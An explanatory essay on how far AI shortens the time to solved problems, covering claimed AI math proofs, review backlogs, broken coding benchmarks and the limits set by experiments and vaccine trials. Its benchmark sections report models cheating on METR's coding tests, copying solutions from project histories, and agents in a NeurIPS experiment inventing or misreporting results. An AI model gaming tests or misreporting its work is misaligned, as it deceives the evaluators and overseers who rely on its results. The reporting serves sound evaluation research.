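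Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the proof's Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument nearly two months after the announcement. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, requires publication in a recognised outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, so it could not award the prize before September 2028 even if the proof is perfect.

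### Three more claims in October

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture is about how little space a set can take up if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. OpenAI's manuscripts from earlier in the month had claimed only the four-dimensional case, so the general claim followed within three weeks.

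The second is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which says that a standard NP-hard problem cannot be solved much faster than exponential time. If the disproof is right, some hard problems can be solved somewhat faster than experts believed. It would not show that P equals NP or affect the time hierarchy theorem.

The third claim shows how an answer can miss the problem people had set. Yang–Mills theory is part of the mathematics physicists use to describe elementary particles, and another Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists and has certain properties. OpenAI said it had proved existence in a 1,147-page manuscript that it gave to a committee of five physicists, who released the Lean code in November. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University points out that the official problem statement rules out "weak existence" unless the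 proof also establishes properties of the result. A weak-existence proof shows roughly that a series of approximations must settle down to something, without showing that this something is the theory people wanted. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind.

The committee later also released the full manuscript. Woit's follow-up, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, describes its assessments as mainly checking that the Lean code matches the claims stated in words, and barely covering much of the other material. A correct formal proof would not settle his objection, because he doubts that the theorem answers the Millennium question.

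### Batches chosen by someone else

OpenAI chose the problems for its October release and decided which results to publish. It is a better test if someone else chooses the problems beforehand. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians built from questions in their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least a couple had been open for years before the people who set them solved them. After experts looked at the answers, OpenAI considered at least five likely to be correct. It had also been confident of a sixth, which turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

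People had already solved the First Proof problems, so these were known to have solutions of manageable length. Open problems may not. FrontierMath Erdős, a set compiled by Epoch AI, contains 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch ran five models on the set with a fixed budget, and the best model solved two problems, or 3 percent.

That is a much lower share than in OpenAI's release, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The models and budgets differ, and mathematicians and AI companies had already been trying AI systems on Erdős's problems for at least a year. As the easier problems get solved, harder ones remain. Epoch also warns against treating the set as a sample of all mathematics. Some later models will have been trained on newly published solutions, so Epoch plans to remove those problems before comparing the models.

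A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A quick literature search is still useful to someone who needs the answer, but it is evidence of how fast AI can find an existing solution, not of how fast it can create one.

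### Rewriting and repairing software

Software has a similar loop, in which a model changes some code, the computer runs it, and tests show whether it works. Jarred Sumner used this approach to port Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript code, to another programming language. The port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. A programmer who wrote 100 lines every working day would need more than 20 years to write that much.

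A port is unusually easy to check. The old program shows what the new one should do, so a computer can run the same tests on both and compare the results. The old program's developers had also made the design decisions long before the 11 days began. A new program has no model to copy, and people often find out what they want from it only after trying an early version. The port's speed is therefore better evidence of how fast software can be translated than of how fast new software can be invented.

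Repairing security flaws is closer to solving a problem from the beginning, because someone first has to find the flaw. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that worked without human help on widely used open-source programs, in which the organisers had planted flaws. A typical repair went as follows:

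1. The system looks for an input that makes the program crash or misbehave.
2. It works out which part of the code is responsible and writes a patch.
3. It rebuilds the program and tries the same input again, to see whether the patch has stopped the fault.
4. It runs the program's ordinary tests, to see whether the patch has broken anything else.

DARPA reported that, on average, a patch took about 45 minutes to produce and a task cost about $152. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

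For an operator whose program has one of these flaws, 45 minutes comes close to meeting the weak form of the claim. But the average excludes the 11 flaws that the systems found but failed to repair, and any they never found. The tests in step 4 can also miss a fault that nobody thought to test for. After the 45 minutes, the program's maintainers still have to accept the patch and its users have to install it.

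### Hours for a few problems, no answer for most

The same pattern appears in the batches of mathematical problems. Some that had been open for decades were solved in hours, but most of the others on the list remained open.

| Batch | Problems posed | Reported solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, OpenAI's attempt | 10 | at least 5 | at least 50% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 result families | about 9% |
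| October release, results with Lean proofs only | about 4,000 | about 156 | about 4% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, best model | 68 | 2 | 3% |

Suppose a hundred people each bring an open problem to a model like OpenAI's. If the October yield applies, nine of them get an answer, after about three hours on average, and 91 get none. The three-hour average covers only the solved problems, so it is a misleading estimate for the next person, who will most likely get no answer.

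Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they study how long patients survive. Some patients are still alive when the study ends, so researchers know only that they survived longer than the study lasted. Leaving out unsolved problems makes solving look much faster than it is, just as leaving out these patients would make the disease look much deadlier. We can't calculate the median solving time for the October batch because fewer than half of its problems have been solved.

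Computing time is easier to adjust for failures. If every failed attempt had also used three hours of computing, the whole batch would have taken about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each family of results, which is still very little for a research result. But OpenAI has not said how much computing the failures used, and a model might work much longer on a problem it can't solve than on one it can.

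An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented ten results on long-standing open problems in the summer of 2026 but left out the failures. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the computing needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its customer prices. That doesn't cover turning the solutions into manuscripts, which people did with the model's help. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked how many other problems had received similar spending without a solution. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which means some of the thinking was done before the model began.

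### Problem selection

How long a solution takes depends as much on the choice of problem as on the model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it turned its model on the Millennium problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one of them. A rumour like that, which most open problems lack, suggests that current methods can solve the problem, so it is reasonable to keep trying after many failures.

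The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison, complained that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now attract a massive AI effort. He worried that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas. The largest efforts go to problems that already look ready to be solved, so the fastest solution times come from an unusually favourable group of problems.

The range is even wider in cost. The ten summer results cost an average of about $200 each to find, while the Millennium effort cost millions, at least ten thousand times as much. Nobody could have spent that on all 4,000 problems in the October batch. The model might have solved some of the remaining problems with a larger budget, and Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI could have tried much harder. Others may need an idea that the model would not find with any budget, or may have no proof.

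### What parallel agents add

Parallel agents help most when success is partly a matter of luck. Suppose one attempt at a problem takes three hours and has a 10 percent chance of success. Twenty-two independent attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. They could take nearly three days if run one after another, but would take three hours if run in parallel.

The calculation doesn't hold if the attempts all fail for the same reason. Copies of one model were trained on the same texts and tend to try the same approaches, so if the first attempt fails because it lacks a necessary idea, the other 21 probably lack it too. With 10,000 agents, OpenAI could divide up the Navier–Stokes problem and follow many approaches at once, but the work still took 88 hours. OpenAI has published too little to show whether a single agent would have succeeded, or how much longer it would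 have needed.

### When did the clock start?

Neither of the times people quote for Navier–Stokes, 90 years and 88 hours, is a good estimate of how long a new problem would take. The 90 years run from the problem to the claimed solution, but for almost all of that time no machine could have helped. The 88 hours cover only the final effort, which could use everything mathematicians had learned about fluids in the meantime. Someone who identifies a problem today can use today's machines from the start, but perhaps won't have 90 years of earlier work to build on.

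First Proof comes closer to the right experiment, since its problems were new to everyone except the people who set them. A stricter version would give a model each problem on the day a mathematician thinks of it, and record how long the model took to solve it or that it never did.

Sometimes work on one problem also solves another without anyone noticing at first. In December 2026, Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing New Scientist, reported that one of OpenAI's papers contained the solution to a harder problem than the one the model had been working on, about the smallest circuits that can carry out a computation. Solving the harder problem had taken no extra time, but nobody knew it had been solved until outside researchers, among them Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, read the proof after OpenAI had published the paper.

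## What happens when answers come faster than they can be checked?

Zamir and the other researchers found the hidden solution only because they had time to read the proof, and few readers have time for 722 manuscripts released in one day. If answers arrive faster but no more people check them, each answer may wait longer to be checked, and the total time to a checked answer can rise even though the thinking is faster.

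### A queue of answers

Suppose a team of reviewers can clear an average of 10 items a week, and items arrive at random. The mean time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

mean time = 1 / (10 − arrivals per week) weeks.

| Arrivals per week | Mean time to the end of the review |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 days |
| 8 | half a week |
| 9 | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks |
| 12 | keeps rising, as the backlog grows by 2 items a week |

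Items have to wait even when the reviewers can keep up on average, because arrivals bunch together. In a quiet week the reviewers run out of work, and they can't save the idle hours for a week when 15 items arrive. If 12 items arrive every week, two more than the reviewers can check, the backlog keeps growing. After a year it is about 104 items, and a new one waits more than ten weeks.

Finding answers faster can therefore make the whole process slower. Suppose researchers take 2 weeks to find each answer and submit 8 answers a week, and review takes another 0.5 weeks, for a total of 2.5 weeks. AI then cuts the search to 0.2 weeks, and the researchers use the time they save to submit 9.75 answers a week. The extra submissions lengthen review to 4 weeks, so the total rises to 4.2 weeks. If the researchers had kept submitting 8 answers a week, the total would have fallen to 0.7 weeks.

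The formula assumes that items arrive independently at a steady average rate, most reviews are short but a few are very long, and the team reviews items one at a time, in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody withdraws an item or skips a review. If items arrived at equal intervals and every review took the same time, no queue would form below 10 items a week. But as long as arrivals or review times vary at random, waits rise steeply when the reviewers are nearly always busy.

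### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

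Developers started using AI at different times. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, a factor of 1.46, because it leaves out changes that affected everyone at the company at once. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

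The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. In the queue example, a team working at 80 percent of its capacity would fall further behind every week if its load doubled. The company avoided this mainly by letting many changes go through without careful human review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
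|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Changes that did get a careful review took longer to merge. Before output surged, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from the first piece of code to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

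The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a flaw can stay hidden for years without anyone reversing the change that caused it. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound, not a typical result.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the share reviewed fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. These contributors already got less review than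 others before AI tools were common, so automation can explain only part of the gap.

### What a formal proof establishes

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small core program checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. If the proof passes, readers can be almost certain that it has no gaps, however long it is. Lean would have rejected the invalid argument in one of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October.

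Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Fermat's last theorem, for instance, is that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive" when translating it, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean would correctly accept a one-line disproof of the mistranslated statement, even though Fermat's theorem is true.

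Someone therefore has to read the theorem's statement and every definition it depends on. They should also have Lean list the axioms the proof uses, in case the author has assumed the difficult part. For a question about whole numbers, these checks may take a few minutes, even if the proof runs to a thousand pages. A problem from physics may need pages of definitions that only a few specialists can judge. Woit's objection to OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is about a statement of this kind.

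### What a test suite establishes

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so programmers rely on tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the programmer expects. A program that passes its tests may still fail on inputs they don't cover.

Tests can also reject a program that works. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used measure of AI coding ability, contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and its repair has to pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed to solve. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the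 description, so a correct repair failed if it used any other name.

The auditors picked problems the model found hard, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems still number about 82, or 16 percent of the 500. Three experts had independently screened every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024 and missed these flaws.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 percent were unsolvable.

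The best models had passed 80.3 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If only about 70 percent of the tasks were sound, the models must have passed some of the broken ones too. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

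A model can pass a test without attempting the task. If its job is to write a program that sorts lists, it could store the sorted versions of the test's lists in the program. METR encountered rule-breaking of this general kind in June 2026, when it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

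The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* and R&D World give the results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

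METR considers none of these a robust measurement. To choose between them, someone has to look at how the model passed each test, even though automatic tests are supposed to make this check unnecessary.

### Judging open-ended research

No test suite can decide whether research is worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra computing power for experiments, but could not see the papers. The original authors, who were best placed to judge the results, then graded them as conference reviewers would.

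The agents did all the engineering, including surveying the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent was looking for a way to detect that a model's data had changed. When the few signals it tried from inside the model didn't work, it concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

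This evidence comes from only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers who designed the test are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. When they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways, but newer models may do better.

Each paper took an expert days to review, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two. If a review takes three days, two agents that each finish a paper every six days would keep one expert constantly busy, and under the queue formula, the wait would have no limit.

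Conferences review papers faster but less reliably. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. A second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Can AI check the work of AI?

A company that runs a thousand agents to produce answers could run another thousand to review them. If arrivals in the queue example rose from 8 to 80 a week and review capacity from 10 to 100, the mean time for an answer to get through review would fall from half a week to a twentieth of a week. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. DeBardeleben expects validation to hold science back, but he accepts that capable agents should make it easier, since much of it is reasoning.

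There is some evidence that AI agents can help with checking. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, agents ran the tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while engineers who reviewed the same candidates counted 249. The agents were too lenient, but they found the same broad kinds of flaw as the engineers.

The agents in the NeurIPS experiment also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. However, both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The agents also made little use of the criticism, mostly adding caveats when they needed a new approach.

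AI reviews can create more work for people too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89 percent of surveyed developers said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. The wait for a human disappears only if people accept the AI's decision without checking it.

### Shared errors

Three reviewers who each miss 10 percent of faults will together miss only 0.1 percent if their mistakes are independent, but still 10 percent if they always miss the same faults.

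AI models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging the predictions of three equally good models reduces the error about as much as averaging those of 1.2 independent models. Forecasting may exaggerate the problem, because everyone gets a surprising event wrong. One of the three models, GPT-4o, is also now old.

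Better models may not stop AI reviewers from sharing the errors of the models they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Using a reviewer from another company may not help much either, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a panel can't detect an error that all its members accept.

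Shared errors are less of a problem when the mistake is a simple slip. In the NeurIPS experiment, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which assistant agents invented or misreported results, and the agent supervising them caught all five. The greater danger is a misconception that the author and the reviewer share. Reviewers need evidence from outside the models to expose it, such as the output of a running program or a formal proof. Sometimes the evidence has to come from an experiment, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that easily generated hypotheses may then accumulate while they wait for laboratory tests.

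### Decisions that someone has to answer for

DeBardeleben also argues that some decisions need a person or institution to be accountable for the outcome. An AI might review all the evidence on the waterworks' new filter in a minute, but the regulator who approves the filter is accountable if people fall ill. An official who signs without reading the evidence saves time but adds no check, like the software reviewers who approved changes without comment.

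Responsibility doesn't always require a person to approve each item. A manufacturer is responsible for everything it sells, even if no inspector looks at each product. A company could likewise accept responsibility in advance for whatever an AI reviewer approves within certain limits, so that those answers could be used without waiting for a person. The software company had begun to approve some changes automatically.

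Someone still has to decide where those limits lie, and a good record may not be enough when failures are rare but severe. After 1,000 approvals without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for website changes but not for drinking-water filters.

### Which checks are getting faster?

Checking is speeding up most where there is a precise standard to check against. Thomas Hales and his colleagues spent more than ten years, ending in 2014, putting his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI reported that the same step took 17 hours for the Navier–Stokes proof, although the code and the paper don't match. Automated code reviewers can respond within seconds, and AI agents can now help find flaws in the tests.

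Careful human review has not sped up in the same way. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developers. Experts still need time to judge whether a theorem matches what people meant or whether a study supports its conclusion.

People can sometimes do this slow work before a problem appears. If an online shop's programmers have already written thorough tests, they can accept a repair minutes after a fault occurs, because they have decided what counts as working. But they can prepare this way only for the kinds of fault they expect.

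## How far can experiments and clinical trials be shortened?

Programmers can run their tests in minutes, but finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks takes much longer. Kevin Kelly bases his objection to "thinkism", the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems, on this difference. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he grants that thinking may be instant for a superhuman AI but adds that "experimental results are not instant". No mind could work out how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Producing it requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years.

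A three-month experiment would last 250,000 years for a mind running a million times faster than ours. A project that needed four such experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, would still take at least a calendar year.

### Anissimov's reply

Michael Anissimov, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, answered Kelly in *Think Twice* by arguing that people often have everything they need for a discovery but fail to make it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody used them to discover cells until 1665. A better mind might therefore find a great deal in the data we already have.

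The examples are good evidence that science has been slow partly because thinking was slow, but they don't show which of today's problems are like the balloon. Anissimov also mentions that many people recognise Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, which suggests that a mind suited to its task needs very little information. But people can do this only because they have seen Napoleon's face before. They use the pixels to choose among faces they remember, and couldn't use them to work out what a stranger looked like.

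He then suggests getting results sooner by running experiments faster, running more of them at once, using less material, and choosing the most informative ones. One machine he describes tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He also suggests replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a tiny grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. This would be quicker, because a fall of 55 metres takes 3.3 seconds and a fall of one millimetre takes about 0.014 seconds.

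Making an experiment smaller saves less time in biology, because a human cell in a dish typically takes about a day to divide whether the dish holds ten cells or ten million. Choosing better experiments helps in every field. Anissimov suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. If each experiment takes a week and they have to run in sequence, the work would still take ten weeks, down from about 19 years.

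Kelly and Anissimov disagree least about simulation. Kelly accepts that a simulated cell could run very fast, but says researchers would have to test it against real cells, at the real cells' speed. Anissimov agrees that models need physical verification, but adds that scientists can then run the verified parts millions of times faster than the real thing. Engineers now design bridges by calculation, for instance, because earlier engineers tested steel and concrete.

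If both are right, solving a problem requires waiting for experiments only when it is the first of its kind. A model that correctly predicts how the liver breaks down hundreds of known drugs could spare researchers some tests of a similar new one, but it would be a poor guide to a drug that works in a way nobody has observed. Predicting effects that take ten years to appear usually requires that someone has already observed similar effects over ten years.

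### A three-year project in 3.6 months

To estimate how much biomedical research could be sped up, Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 measured or estimated speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3x or very large (above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive ones). One system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, a task that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. Another went from literature search to finished computer experiments in about 8 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks. At the low end, a chemistry robot made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120.

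They used these figures to choose two sets of acceleration factors. For current AI, as it spreads through research, they assumed 2x for both cognitive and physical tasks. For a future AI that does expert research with little or no supervision, they assumed 100x for cognitive tasks and 25x for physical ones. They applied the factors to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are fixed time, in which cells grow or a tumour develops.

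| Cognitive work | Laboratory work, except the fixed 3 months | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | As now | 36 | 1x |
| 2x | 2x | 19.5 | 1.8x |
| As now | 25x | 27.4 | 1.3x |
| 100x | As now | 12.2 | 3x |
| 100x | 25x | 3.6 | 10x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3 | 12x |

The last row uses the same formula for the limiting case of infinitely fast researchers and robots. Once the project takes 3.6 months, they would save only another 18 days. Fixed time grows from 8 percent of the original project to 83 percent of the 3.6-month one, as Amdahl's law implies.

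The result depends heavily on the three fixed months, a figure Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed for the example. With six fixed months, the speed-up would be 5.6x and could never exceed 6x. A study of ageing in mice, which live for two or three years, would gain much less. The researchers also left out changes of method, such as replacing an experiment with a simulation, because they considered them too hard to predict. The calculation could therefore underestimate what a very capable AI would achieve.

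The factors of 100x and 25x may be too high, because they come from single tasks, often under favourable conditions. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare them with projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought the factor too high, as did seven of eight for carrying out experiments and seven of eight for generating hypotheses. One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Another had studied an effect three months after an intervention, so that wait could not be shortened.

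The experts found large speed-ups more plausible for paperwork. Four of seven thought a 100x speed-up was about right for ethics approval, and four of eight thought so for writing manuscripts. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each round. Nearly all of that time is waiting, and no biological process requires it. But all eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to limit progress, and two considered it crucial. Eight people are too few to settle the right speed-up for any task, and none of them has worked with an AI as capable as the one in the scenario.

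### What automated laboratories can speed up

In an automated laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software often chooses the next one based on the results so far. According to a review that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, such laboratories should discover materials and molecules 10 to 100 times faster. By its estimate, the robots themselves contribute a factor of 2, working day and night a factor of 2 to 3, and choosing experiments well a factor of 5 to 20. That last estimate supports Anissimov's view that choosing experiments cleverly can save a great deal of time.

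One protein-engineering project took six months, including delays in shipping materials. The researchers thought better planning could have cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. These estimates suggest that the biology itself required only a small part of the six months.

One commercial laboratory claims that it produces publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months, and that its customers publish after one year instead of almost two. If the company's figures are right, making one stage 90 times faster cut the time to publication by only about half.

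For now, robots can do only some kinds of experiment. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), the Stanford data scientist James Zou says that automation works mostly for some chemistry and becomes much harder with animals. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Better robots and more money could remove these obstacles, but researchers studying aging in mice would still have to wait for the mice to age.

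### More hypotheses than anyone can test

A survey of working scientists suggests that the queue for experiments is already growing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), combined the survey with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. Scientists reported that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week, and they put most of that time into more research. Someone who works 45 hours a week could therefore do the same work in about 38 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2x.

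Hall reports that about 44 percent of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved downstream, towards experiments and validation, over the previous two years, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who saved time with AI, almost nine in ten spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter.

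These are scientists' own estimates, and people judge such effects poorly. The study recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Several of the study's leaders work for the company that makes Gemini, although the finding of a growing backlog does little to promote it.

A longer list of hypotheses delays discoveries only if good ones have to wait behind bad ones. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, says the team did not examine the quality of the backlog, though he suspects many of the ideas are worth considering. He is optimistic that AI can help rank them. If it ranks them well, a laboratory that can run only 20 experiments a year can run the best 20. But about half of the scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so the ideas that are easiest to test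 may go first.

Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explain why the generate-and-check loop that has worked in mathematics transfers badly to medicine. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and their results are often ambiguous, so an AI gets little feedback and gets it late.

### From sequence to vaccine in 342 days

The COVID-19 vaccines are probably the best-known case of a fast medical solution. The table gives the timeline of the vaccine that Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health, starting when Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus.

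| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making doses and preparing the first trial, up to the first injection | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials of safety and dose, up to the start of the main trial | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Main trial, up to the first result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| More data and review, up to emergency authorisation in the US | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |
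| Total | | 342 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days, less than 1 percent of the total time. The design took only two days because of earlier work. Researchers studying MERS, a related disease, had already worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Others had spent decades learning to deliver genetic instructions to cells.

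The later stages of COVID-19 vaccine development were also fast. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, took about four years to develop in the 1960s. In 2020, companies prepared each trial before the previous one had finished and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Governments covered much of the financial risk. These changes removed delays that had served to limit financial losses rather than to protect patients.

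Some of the remaining time was harder to remove. Volunteers received their second dose 28 days after the first, and the main analysis counted illnesses only from two weeks after that, so the trial's first six weeks could not contribute to its main result. US regulators also wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half of the participants. Even if all 30,000 volunteers had joined on the first day, the dosing interval and the safety rule would together have taken about three months.

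The vaccine designed by 13 January turned out to work, but nobody knew that in January, so the other 340 days still mattered. The German company CureVac designed a vaccine on the same general principle that was only about 48 percent effective against illness in its main trial. Skipping the trials safely would have required a way to tell in advance which of the two would do well.

### Why some trials wait for people to fall ill

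Moderna's main vaccine trial was event-driven, meaning it ended after a set number of COVID-19 cases rather than on a set date. Half the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, and the researchers then waited to see who caught the disease in ordinary life. At the first analysis, 90 people in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group had fallen ill.

People who stay healthy in both groups say little about whether the vaccine works, so the precision of the result depends mainly on the number of cases. Roughly,

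time needed = cases needed / (participants × share who fall ill each month).

Suppose a trial needs 150 cases and has 30,000 participants, of whom 0.2 percent fall ill each month. That gives 60 cases a month, so the trial takes two and a half months. Doubling either the number of participants or the infection rate would halve that time. If the infection rate fell to a tenth of its original level, the trial would take more than two years.

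A worsening epidemic speeds up vaccine trials. Moderna had planned its first analysis for 53 cases, but infections rose so quickly in the autumn of 2020 that the analysis included 95. Researchers testing a Zika vaccine were held back because the epidemic faded before enough volunteers had been exposed.

Researchers can infect volunteers on purpose instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. The US regulator approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 after a trial of this kind, which took days, whereas an ordinary trial would have depended on an outbreak. But such a trial is acceptable only if doctors can reliably treat the disease, and it works only for diseases that develop quickly.

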